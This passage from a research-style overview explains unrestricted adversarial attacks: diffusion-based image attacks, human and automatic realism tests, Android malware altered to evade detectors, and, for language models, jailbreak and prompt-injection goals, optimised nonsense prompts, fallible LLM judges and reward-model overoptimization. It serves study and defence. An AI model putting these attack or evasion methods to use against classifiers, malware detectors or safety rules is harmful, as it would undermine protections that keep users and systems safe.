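Adversarial training failed against this attack because the generator could be retrained to find new pictures that fooled the classifier. In each round, Dunn and colleagues retrained the generator, added 80,000 of its pictures to the training data and trained the classifier until it labelled almost all of them correctly. Even after 30 rounds, more than 80% of the pictures from a newly retrained generator fooled the classifier.

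On ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues started with BigGAN, a large published generator. After at most 40 further training steps, more than 99% of its pictures fooled the classifier. It took about 100 steps to get the classifier to give over 10% of them one particular wrong label. The pictures' Inception Score, an automatic measure of quality for which higher is better, typically fell from 70 to 12. The success rates are based only on the classifier's answers, so some of the pictures counted as fooling it may no longer show the intended object.

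### Editing an existing picture

Other attackers start from a real photograph and change a property that people tend to ignore. They choose a type of edit T with adjustable settings θ and search for settings that make f(T(x, θ)) wrong. If the edit rotates every hue by one angle and shifts the saturation by one amount, the search covers just two numbers, although nearly every pixel in a colour photograph may change. Such a small search is easy, but there may be no setting that fools the model.

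Researchers have built these attacks from several types of edit. Colour attacks recolour all or part of a picture, and texture attacks change the surface patterns of objects. Spatial attacks move pixels slightly instead of changing their values, like the one-pixel shift of the black-and-white picture. Style attacks include transferring make-up to a face to fool a face-recognition system. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) also describes a method that changes several meaningful attributes of a picture at once through a generative model's internal representation.

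An edited photograph usually keeps its label, so the attacker needs less help from people than with a picture made from scratch. But hand-designed edits limit what the attack can do. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, tested two colour attacks, ReColorAdv and cAdv. They made pictures that fooled a ResNet-50 classifier, then gave them to ten other models. ReColorAdv's pictures caused errors 39.4% of the time and cAdv's 40.9%, compared with about 11% for unaltered photographs. The pictures often had visibly distorted colours. Attacks that edit with a generative model caused errors about 60% of the time in the same test.

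### How a diffusion model makes an adversarial picture

Most recent attacks of this type use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which applies the idea to distance images from laser scanners, attributes the shift from GANs to diffusion models' better pictures. Alotaibi and Ahmed list eighteen papers on diffusion attacks against image classifiers, the earliest from 2023.

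During training, a program mixes real pictures with random noise:

> xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise

Here x₀ is the clean picture, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. When ᾱₜ = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. A pixel value of 0.5 combined with a noise value of 1 becomes 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.

A network learns to predict the noise, which also gives an estimate of the clean picture. If it predicts a noise value of 0.9 for that pixel, the estimate is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.575, close to the true 0.5. Removing all the noise in one step usually gives a poor picture, so the program removes only a little. At the next level, ᾱ might be 0.81, and the program adds 0.9 times the estimate to 0.44 times the predicted noise, which gives about 0.91. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the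 noise and removes a little until none is left.

Guidance controls what the picture shows. The network predicts the noise once with a label such as "shark" and once without it. The difference between the two predictions indicates how to make the picture more like a shark, and the program exaggerates that difference. An attacker can add a second kind of guidance, from the classifier under attack:

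1. Start from random noise.
2. Predict the noise, guided towards the label that people should see.
3. Estimate the clean picture and give this estimate to the target classifier.
4. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of the wrong label, multiply it by a strength s, and shift the picture by the result.
5. Move to the next, lower noise level and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.
6. Keep the picture if the classifier gets it wrong.

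AdvDiff, a 2024 attack, adds the classifier's gradient to every denoising step in this way. Using the estimated clean picture in step 3 is a later refinement, which helps because an ordinary classifier isn't trained on noisy pictures and gives poor guidance on them.

A picture generated from scratch has no fixed original, but it can still fool a classifier for the same reason as a norm-bounded attack. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) compared pictures generated from the same noise with and without the classifier's gradient, and found that the two versions often looked almost identical. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls each picture towards natural images while the gradient pushes it towards the nearest region with the wrong label. For a classifier without adversarial training, such a region is usually so close to a natural image that a person can't see the difference.

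Collins and colleagues wanted errors more like those that models make on unaltered photographs. These often come from misleading context, as when a model that associates sharks with the sea fails to recognise a shark lying on sand. To produce such errors, they averaged the classifier's scores over several rotated, cropped or shifted copies of the picture, because tiny adversarial changes often stop working after such transformations. Averaging alone was not enough and could make the pictures less like natural images, so they also guided the diffusion model towards pictures with features of both the true class and the wrong one.

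The resulting pictures fooled other classifiers more often than pictures made by earlier methods, and fooled the model used to make them about as often. But adding features of the wrong class can make it less clear what a picture shows. For example, a shark is still a shark when shown on sand, but a picture halfway between a shark and another fish may have no clear label.

### When the attacker cannot see the target's gradient

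An attacker without the target's gradient can again use a surrogate model. In many such attacks, the attacker starts with a real photograph and runs the denoising process backwards to find a noisy version from which the diffusion model would rebuild the photograph. The attacker changes this version slightly and then denoises it, so that the change becomes part of a natural-looking picture. DiffAttack, an early method of this kind, works on a compressed representation of the picture instead of its pixels.

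To find a useful change, the program has to compute a gradient through every denoising step. Normally it stores the intermediate results of each step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Pan and colleagues avoid this by making each step exactly reversible, so the program can recompute earlier results instead of storing them. It keeps two copies of the compressed picture and updates each copy using the other. In a simplified example, the copies are the numbers 2 and 1. Adding the square of the first to the second gives 2 and 5, and then adding the square of the second to the first gives 27 and 5. To reverse this, the program subtracts 25 from 27 to recover the 2, then subtracts 4 from 5 to recover the 1.

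This cut peak memory use from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and left the success rate almost unchanged. Pan and colleagues also restricted the changes to the coarse structure of the compressed picture, which made the results look more like the originals but lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%.

The full method was tested on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and eleven classifiers. Its average success rate on the ten models not used as the surrogate was 65.0% with Swin-B as the surrogate, 62.7% and 56.6% with two others, and 43.0% with Inception-v3. The choice of surrogate therefore mattered much more than the method's improvement over its best competitor, which was between 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points. An attacker who first extracted a close copy of the target might avoid a poorly matched surrogate.

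The alternative is to query the target itself. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, did this during the last five of 20 denoising steps. At each step, their program finds the most likely wrong label and tests small random changes to the compressed picture. In one version, it estimates the gradient as

> the average of u · (S(x + ηu) − S(x)) / η

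where u is a random direction, η is a small number and S is the log-probability of the wrong label. Directions that raise the probability of the wrong label count positively, and directions that lower it count negatively. The program shifts the picture accordingly, within a limit, and continues denoising. With up to 120 queries at the start and after each of the five steps, an image costs at most 720 queries.

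Chen and colleagues also tried guiding the diffusion model itself towards the most likely wrong label, which needs only one extra query per step. They compared their methods with attacks that rely on surrogates, including the colour attack Natural Color Fool and the diffusion attacks ACA and APA-GC. The table gives averages over eleven classifiers. FID is an automatic measure of picture quality, and lower is better.

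| Attack | Queries to the target per image | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | 0 | 58.4% | 67.6 |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 0 | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| NatADiff | 0 | 34.3% | 66.1 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, no added guidance | up to 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, moderate guidance | up to 725 | 7.9% | 63.0 |
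| Chen and colleagues, strong guidance | up to 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

The comparison favours the query attacks because the other attacks never query the target model, but it still shows how much an attacker can gain from a few hundred queries. On four adversarially trained models, the attack without added guidance reduced average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%, again with up to 720 queries.

The attack needs the target's probabilities. Chen and colleagues also adapted an existing attack, Latent-HSJA, that uses only the predicted label, and tested it on ResNet-50. The model's accuracy was 37.9% after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. Extra queries weakened the attack because they brought the pictures closer to the originals and to the boundary between classes. Many pictures then returned to the correct class when their colours were rounded to save them as ordinary image files. A service that returns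 only labels would therefore be harder to attack with these methods.

### What a generator leaves out

A search through a generator can find only the fooling inputs that the generator can produce. In the two-feature example, the model also makes an error at (0.45, −0.8), where the true label is 0 and the logit is 0.7. The generator never produces this point because its values of a never exceed 0.4. If a search finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the generator may be unable to produce the inputs that would fool it. For example, Dunn and colleagues' MNIST generators produced no picture intended as a 0 that was classified as a 1, and either explanation is possible.

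A generator trained only on clean digits would also be unlikely to draw a digit with a line across it, like the ones Gilmer and colleagues used to fool Mądry and colleagues' network. Song and colleagues made small pixel changes partly to extend the range of images the generator could produce. These changes raised the success rate on house numbers from 84.2% to 91.6% but lowered it on faces from 91.1% to 86.7%.

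Pushing harder towards the wrong label usually makes the pictures less realistic. Each time Chen and colleagues increased the guidance, the classifiers' accuracy fell and the FID worsened. But how much realism is lost depends on the method. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit on changes to the compressed picture from 0.02 to 0.1, accuracy on two classifiers fell from 78.9% to 22.4%, while the FID rose only from 57.7 to 59.9.

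A good quality score also does not guarantee that the picture still shows the same thing. ACA had the best FID of the surrogate-based attacks in the comparison, but in one example that Chen and colleagues show, it added another aircraft to the scene.

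## How is it decided whether an attack input is valid and realistic?

The aircraft that ACA added to a scene shows that a picture can get a good quality score and still not show what it should. Writers often use "realistic" to cover three separate tests:

- **Label:** people agree on what the input shows.
- **Appearance:** the input looks natural, or at least shows no sign of tampering.
- **Delivery:** the attacker can get the input into the real system, past its cameras, file formats and other checks.

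A handwritten 7 with a line drawn across it has a clear label but may look altered. People may disagree on the label of a generated picture halfway between a shark and another fish, even if it looks like a photograph. A generated image of a stop sign could have a clear label and look real but still be useless against a self-driving car, because the attacker can't send a file to the car's camera.

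Which tests matter depends on the attacker. A thief with a stolen phone needs to pass only the delivery test, while someone who wants a changed road sign to stay up for weeks needs to pass all three. Results on one test are also weak evidence about the others.

### Asking people

To test labels, researchers usually show people one picture at a time and ask what is in it. People sometimes disagree, so researchers need a rule for combining their answers. Song and colleagues took the majority vote of five workers, whereas Brown and colleagues' bird-or-bicycle contest requires all judges to agree.

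Suppose each of five judges independently accepts a picture with probability 0.9. All five accept it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59.0%. For a majority, at least three must accept it:

> 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991

The same picture therefore passes 99.1% of the time under majority vote and 59.0% of the time under unanimity. If each judge accepts a more doubtful picture with probability 0.6, it passes 68.3% of the time under majority vote and 7.8% under unanimity. Majority vote accepts many pictures that a large minority of judges would label differently, while unanimity rejects a clear picture whenever one judge makes a mistake.

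In practice, an unclear picture tends to confuse all the judges, so their votes are not independent. If nine pictures in ten are clear to everyone and the tenth is clear to nobody, each judge accepts 90% of the pictures, and 90% pass under either rule. Researchers have to report how the votes on each picture split to show how much the rule matters.

Tests of appearance vary more. Some make people choose between two answers. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns norm-bounded attacks on models that take both pictures and text, used 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures. People labelled 42% of the altered ones "perturbed" when ε was 16, and 27.4% when it was 8. These figures show how well the changes were hidden only when compared with the share of untouched pictures that people called perturbed, which rose when ε was reduced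 to 8. Someone who saw no difference and called 42% of all the pictures perturbed at random would produce the same 42% for the altered ones.

In another test from the same paper, ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks. The researchers said that half the pictures were altered, although all were, and asked each person to pick the 20 most altered. The participants picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Since everyone had to pick half of the pictures, the four rates had to average about 50%, so the test can rank the attacks but can't show whether any of them is hard to notice.

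Other researchers show people an original beside its altered version. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), an attack on systems that use product pictures to recommend purchases, had 100 volunteers judge 50 such pairs. A score near 0.5 means the volunteers could not tell the two pictures apart. This test is stricter than most real situations, in which a person sees only the altered picture.

People can notice a change even when it stays within a norm bound. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), 127 people rated unaltered pictures and pictures altered by several attacks, each with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. More than half called the changes made by SimBA and Square Attack "very much visible", but SimBA-DCT's pictures scored close to the originals.

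### What did SCOOTER find?

*SCOOTER* is the largest of these studies. Under its narrow definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, people must give the altered picture the same label as the original and rate it, within a small tolerance, as no more modified than the original.

The ratings are relative to pictures from the same source because many ImageNet photographs have low resolution or odd lighting, and an altered picture should not lose points for sharing these flaws.

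The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online service for paid studies. To take part, people had to pass a colour-vision test without a mistake and then spot the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed each rated 50 genuine pictures and 50 from a single attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers used six more images to check attention, for example by including a written instruction to choose a certain answer, and excluded anyone who failed two of them. Of about 600 people invited, 346 provided usable ratings. Many of the others had failed the colour test despite declaring normal colour vision, and the researchers suspected that some weren't paying attention.

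The researchers used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the two average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points and requires the data to rule this out in both directions. An ordinary significance test would suit this study badly, because failing to find a difference could simply mean there were too few ratings. The researchers chose 0.2 by simulating groups of 50 participants and observing how much the average rating of genuine pictures varied between groups, so the tolerance reflects chance variation among raters rather than the point at which a person becomes suspicious.

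All six attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and started from 2,966 photographs that it classified correctly. The first three attacks in the table change colours, and the other three use diffusion models.

| Attack | Raters | Photographs turned into errors | Mean rating, genuine | Mean rating, adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 74 | 14.2% | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.984 |
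| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.593 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.716 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.386 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.106 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.870 |

The test did not establish equivalence for any attack. Even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance, which is strong evidence that people can see the changes, although a failed equivalence test alone would not prove it. In a seventh study, the researchers tested GA-DMI-FSA, which creates its pictures using other models and looks for the smallest change that works. Its gap was about 1.0, but it fooled the target with only 108 of the 2,966 photographs.

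Newer methods were not always harder for people to spot. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, only shifts a picture's hue and saturation, yet it had a smaller gap than DiffAttack. Natural Color Fool was by far the most successful against the classifier, but also the easiest for people to spot.

The other pictures in a session also affected the ratings. People who saw AdvPP's or ACA's pictures rated genuine photographs lower than other participants did, and took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 for the others. They seem to have become less sure of what a genuine photograph looks like. The gap between the genuine and adversarial ratings is therefore better for comparing attacks than the adversarial rating alone. SemanticAdv's pictures were rated slightly more natural than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap.

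The study's design probably made the attacks easier to spot. Participants had answered an advertisement that read "How good are you at detecting modified images?", so they were looking for changes that a casual viewer might miss. Fooling the robust classifier may also have required larger changes than fooling an ordinary one, since the colour changes were stronger than in the sample pictures from the original papers, although those samples may have been the best examples. The study is good evidence that alert viewers notice these attacks on a robust model. It did not test the label condition, because participants rated how modified a picture looked without naming what it showed.

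### Can an automatic score replace people?

Many researchers rely on automatic scores because a human study of this kind costs about £215 per attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed compare diffusion attacks on five criteria, none of which is a human rating of realism.

FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares two sets of pictures. A program feeds every picture through an image network and records the resulting features. It then calculates the average and spread of the features in each set. For a single feature with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the distance is

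> (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The full version of FID uses many features and accounts for how they vary together. Suppose four genuine pictures have the feature values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and an attack changes these to 8, 6, 4 and 2. Every picture has changed, but the average and spread are the same, so the distance is 0. FID can't show whether a particular picture looks wrong or has kept its label.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how different an altered picture is from its original. It adds up the differences between the activations the two pictures produce at several layers of a neural network, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Because it needs an original, it can't score a picture made from scratch. It also doesn't measure how natural a picture looks, so repainting a wall in a picture can produce a large LPIPS distance even if the result looks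 ordinary.

No-reference quality scores are computed from the image alone, using either the statistics of natural photographs or a model trained on people's quality ratings. But a clean, sharp fake may score higher than a grainy photograph, and these scores don't measure whether the image matches its label.

*SCOOTER* calculates a Fréchet distance like FID, but with features from a newer network. This distance ranked the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to people's ratings of the adversarial pictures. Natural Color Fool, whose pictures people found the most obviously modified, had the best (lowest) distance, at 147, while AdvPP had the worst, at 1,865. The reversal may be partly because the distance tends to be higher for small sets, and AdvPP produced only 241 successful pictures. If so, the score partly reflects how often an attack succeeds, which is unrelated to how its pictures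 look.

Scores for individual pictures did a little better. The researchers compared 15 measures that use the original picture, including LPIPS, with people's ratings of each picture. TOPIQ was the best overall, with correlations of 0.459 for SemanticAdv and 0.267 for DiffAttack. No measure had a correlation above 0.17 for any of the other four attacks. Noisy ratings could explain some of these low correlations, because Natural Color Fool's pictures had fewer than two ratings each on average. But AdvPP's pictures had about ten each, and the best correlation for that attack was still only 0.097.

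The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures as well as text, rate each picture on its own. It gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the genuine photographs. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the pictures from four of the attacks, but to only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Rating a full set of 2,966 pictures would have cost about $4.90. GPT-4o is therefore a cheap way to reject crude attacks before paying for a human study, but it often missed the pictures that people also found hardest, though a newer model might do better.

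A score also becomes less informative once an attack optimises for it. Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, warp a picture by moving three points on it, roughly as a change of camera position would. While the attack runs, they train a second network to distinguish warped pictures from originals, and the attack looks for a warp that fools both this network and the target. Fooling the second network is therefore not independent evidence of realism, because the attack selected the pictures for doing so. Likewise, a low LPIPS is not independent evidence when the attack minimised LPIPS. Naderi and colleagues also used human judges, and reported an average success rate of 93.5% on handwritten digits and house numbers.

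### When the input is a program or an object

A malicious app is a valid attack input only if it installs, runs and does its damage. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, the numbers a classifier receives, from the problem space, the real objects those numbers describe. An attacker who can set each pixel separately can turn almost any list of pixel values into a picture. With software, an attacker may find features that fool the classifier but have no way to build a working program that has them.

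Pierazzi and colleagues ask researchers to state four things about an attack:

- which changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it;
- which functions must stay the same, and which tests confirm this;
- what makes the result plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which ordinary processing it must survive, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

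An attack that works when only an input's features are changed can fail when the attacker builds the real object. Suppose a classifier adds up the weights of an app's features and reports malware when the total is above 0. A malicious app scores 3, and the attacker wants to add a harmless-looking feature with a weight of −4, which would bring the total to −1. But the code that provides this feature also needs another component, with a weight of +2. The real app scores 1, so the classifier still detects it. Pierazzi and colleagues call additions like this extra component side-effect features. They also proved that an attack on the features is necessary for a real attack but not sufficient.

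Their own attack copies pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malware. Each piece comes with everything it needs to work, but sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs and the malware behaves as before. The condition is a logic puzzle that is very hard for an automatic code checker to solve, so the checker doesn't remove the piece as unused code. The attack adds at most one permission per piece, and none that Android lists as dangerous. As a basic check, the researchers installed and started each altered app on a simulated phone, though they could not test everything it might do.

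When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, the attack defeated both DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, and a version hardened to make attackers change more features. The hardened version forced the attack to add more features, but the altered apps still mostly resembled harmless ones in size and other statistics. Counting changed features, as a norm does, therefore overestimated the protection that hardening provided.

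Pierazzi and colleagues reported a 100% success rate, but only for apps that their code-copying tool processed without an error. Depending on the setting, the tool did this for between 73.3% and 89.5% of the malware they tried to alter. They attribute the errors to bugs in the tool, so a better tool might remove them. They also left out malware that the classifier had already missed, which is sensible because an attacker would have no reason to alter it.

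An attack that uses a physical object has to work through a camera that the attacker doesn't control. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack on face recognition that used printed spectacle frames. Its designers used only printable colours, made the frames work when the head turned, and kept the colour transitions smooth so that the frames would look like ordinary glasses. The attack could still fail under certain lighting or at a different distance from the camera. Similarly, an altered recording that fooled a speech recogniser still worked after added noise and MP3 compression, but not when played through a loudspeaker.

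A single photograph in which an adversarial object fools a model is weak evidence that the attack works in practice. Researchers should report how often it succeeds across different distances, angles and lighting. One success may be enough to unlock a phone that allows several attempts, but a car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches, and the attack may have to succeed in most of those images.

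### How should a reported success rate be read?

A success rate can refer to any stage of an attack. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 pictures, of which 450 fool the model. Judges agree that 360 of these still show the intended subject, and 180 of the 360 still work after the attacker prints them and photographs the prints. Researchers could report a success rate of 45%, 80% or 50%, depending on the stage, but only 18% of the original pictures passed every test. Readers need to know how many inputs the researchers started with and which ones they excluded before they calculated the rate.

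The choice of judges matters as much. An automatic score, a majority vote of unscreened workers and a unanimous panel can give very different results for the same pictures. Results can also vary greatly depending on whether the judges are looking for changes.

Finally, the acceptance rate for adversarial inputs should be compared with the rate for genuine inputs that the same judges assessed in the same way. If they accept 80% of the adversarial pictures and 82% of the genuine ones, the adversarial pictures are almost as realistic as the genuine ones. But if they accept 99% of the genuine ones, about a fifth of the adversarial pictures have visible flaws.

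## What changes when the target is a language model?

A picture made to fool a classifier usually has to show something people can label, but many attacks on language models have no such requirement. *Position*, by Javier Rando and colleagues, attributes this difference to what the defender is trying to prevent.

### Goals that depend on the input and goals that do not

Whether "dog" is a wrong answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", it is correct. The attacker has to get the answer "dog" while the picture still shows a cat, and the norm bound is a rough way of keeping it a picture of a cat.

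If a language model must never give instructions for building explosives, that rule applies to every input, so it doesn't matter how close the input is to an original. Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules, almost always let the attacker submit any text.

Whether an attack on a language model needs a constraint depends on the attacker's goal. If a shop uses a language model to sort reviews into good and bad, an attacker who rewrites a bad review as a good one has achieved nothing, so the altered review must still be a bad one. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page. If the goal is to make the model send an email that its user never asked for, no such constraint is needed, because a tester can check whether the email was sent.

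Jailbreaks also have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit for images, so researchers lack a common scale for comparing attacks. Some studies even let the attacker retrain the model. This would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone can ruin one by training it badly. But an attacker who wants dangerous information from a language model may not care what else the retraining damages.

Rando and colleagues argue that the same knowledge can be expressed in a great many ways, including in pieces that look harmless separately. It is therefore hard even to state what a language model must never produce. They are responding to the view that a ban on certain content might be easier to enforce because it applies to every input, whereas a classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" but never give a cat that label.

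### Searching for a prompt that produces a chosen text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it receives is the prompt. If the prompt consists of tokens p₁, …, pₙ and the attacker wants the target text t₁, …, tₘ, the search problem is:

> minimise −log P(t₁, …, tₘ | p₁, …, pₙ) over all prompts of n tokens

The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a short target have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the target has a probability of 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. A prompt that raises them to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 gives the target a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.43. Finding such a prompt is the same problem as finding a fooling input, with a text as the chosen output.

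For harmful content, the target text is only a proxy. Researchers who don't want to write out a full harmful response often use a short target, such as an opening that agrees to help. The model may produce that opening and then continue with something useless, or it may give harmful information in words that the target doesn't contain. An attacker can also meet the objective trivially by asking the model to repeat the target text, which may work almost every time but requires the attacker to have the text already. Rando and colleagues use this case to show that "any input that leads to harmful content" is too broad a definition of an attack. A useful definition has to consider what the attacker gained.

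Searching for an adversarial input is harder with text than with images. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see the loss fall slightly, but can only replace a token with a different one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts, and about 320,000 ways to change a single token in one of them. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the vectors that represent tokens, so it gives only a rough estimate of the effect of replacing a token.

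An image attack with no limit on how far the input can change should always succeed, since the attacker can submit a different picture, so a failure means that the test is faulty. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that experiments on language models lack this check. Automated attacks on these models often fail even without a limit, and even when the model has no added defence. In tests from 2024, people working by hand found attacks that automated searches missed. A failed search is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for a classifier.

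### Nonsense prompts that work like ordinary ones

In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), Melamed, McCabe and colleagues studied the search problem with harmless text. They took 100 ordinary prompts, such as "Describe the star formation process", and looked for other prompts that would make Vicuna-7B, a small open language model, respond the same way.

A model can give many responses to one prompt, so the researchers compared probabilities over all of them. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

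> KL(p* ‖ p) = the average of log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p), over responses d that the model gives to p*

Here p* is the original prompt and p is its replacement. Suppose only two responses are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under p* and 0.5 each under p. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if both prompts gave the same probabilities.

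Nobody can list every response a real model could give, so Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each original prompt. The first term in the formula doesn't depend on p, so the replacement that makes those 100 responses most probable has the lowest estimated divergence. This is the target-text objective with 100 targets instead of one. Their program used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tested some of them, kept the best and repeated.

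For comparison, GPT-4 guessed the prompt from the sampled responses. The table gives the divergence from the original for GPT-4's readable guess and for a prompt the program optimised.

| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | 14.0 | 4.3 |
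| I started eating healthier. | 41.8 | 23.9 |

GPT-4's guess for the first prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The optimised version reproduces the model's behaviour much more closely than this guess does, even though it begins "Produ bundcules", ends "of stars efect" and has Cyrillic letters in between.

Each divergence is a sum over the whole response. If a response has 200 tokens and the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 4.4 makes each token about 2% less likely on average than under the original prompt, while 16.3 makes it about 8% less likely. In the successful cases, the optimised prompts are therefore close but not exact substitutes for the original. In the last row, the search improved on GPT-4's guess but still ended far from the original.

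When the search started from GPT-4's guess, its result was closer to the original than that guess in 92% of cases, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the prompts more readable by penalising unlikely wording. The penalised prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but the unpenalised search came closer to the original in 70% of comparisons.

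Prompts optimised on Vicuna often worked on other models too. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 3 according to how well they answered the original prompt. On Vicuna-7B, 71 of the 100 prompts received the top rating, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. These models are now old, and the ratings come from an automated judge. Some of the transfer may simply be because many optimised prompts keep recognisable words from the readable guess, such as "aerate soil" in the prompt about soil.

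Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what the tokens in such prompts do. They chose sentence endings that a model called Pythia-6.9B had produced from encyclopedia text, and searched for ten-token prompts that would produce exactly the same endings. Their main analysis covered 208 successful prompts:

- In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the output. The shortened prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average, and many of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation or fragments of code.
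- The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace. It usually led naturally into the text that followed, even when the rest of the prompt looked like nonsense.
- Some of the other tokens were fillers with many unrelated substitutes, while others carried meaning. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt changed a phrase about the largest city in Arizona to one about the largest city in Canada.

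The researchers could also delete an average of 61% of the tokens from the original encyclopedia passages and still get the same continuation. Nonsense prompts may therefore work partly because the model relies on a few words and their order even in normal prose. But Melamed and colleagues found that replacing a token with an "unknown" marker generally disrupted nonsense prompts more than natural ones.

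Many different prompts can also be almost equally good. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) tested every possible prompt up to a set length on simple models that predict sequences of zeros and ones. Many prompts near the best one had nearly the same divergence, close to zero. A real language model has far too many possible prompts for such a test, but the result fits the experience with pictures, where a vast number of inputs produce a chosen output.

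### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

Melamed and colleagues could measure divergence with a formula, but there is no formula for whether content is harmful. Early studies of jailbreaks just searched responses for certain phrases. Most later studies use another language model as a judge to classify each response as harmful or not.

Judges make several kinds of error. According to Rando and colleagues, many count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the response is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge, since it is itself a model. If a defence filters responses with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful responses, so the defence gets a nearly perfect score while letting them through. Schwinn and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Newer judges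 may do better, but a study that uses a company's model as its judge can become hard to repeat once the company changes that model.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort results when successful attacks are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of these but also 10% of the harmless ones. It counts 45 + 95 = 140 successes, almost three times the true number. An automated attack that keeps the highest-scoring responses would make this worse, because it would select the judge's mistakes along with the real successes.

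Human judges don't fully solve the problem. People disagree about what is harmful, and a non-expert may not be able to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Testers also need to measure how useful the model remains, since a model that refuses every request would pass any test for harmful content.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Developers also use automated judges in training. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, then scores new ones. The developer trains a language model to produce high-scoring responses, or generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods search for text that produces a chosen output from the reward model, in this case a high score, so they can find the reward model's errors even though nobody intends an attack.

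Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called its scores the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised responses against each proxy and checked the gold reward of those responses.

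The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold reward closely followed the formula

> R = d(α − βd)

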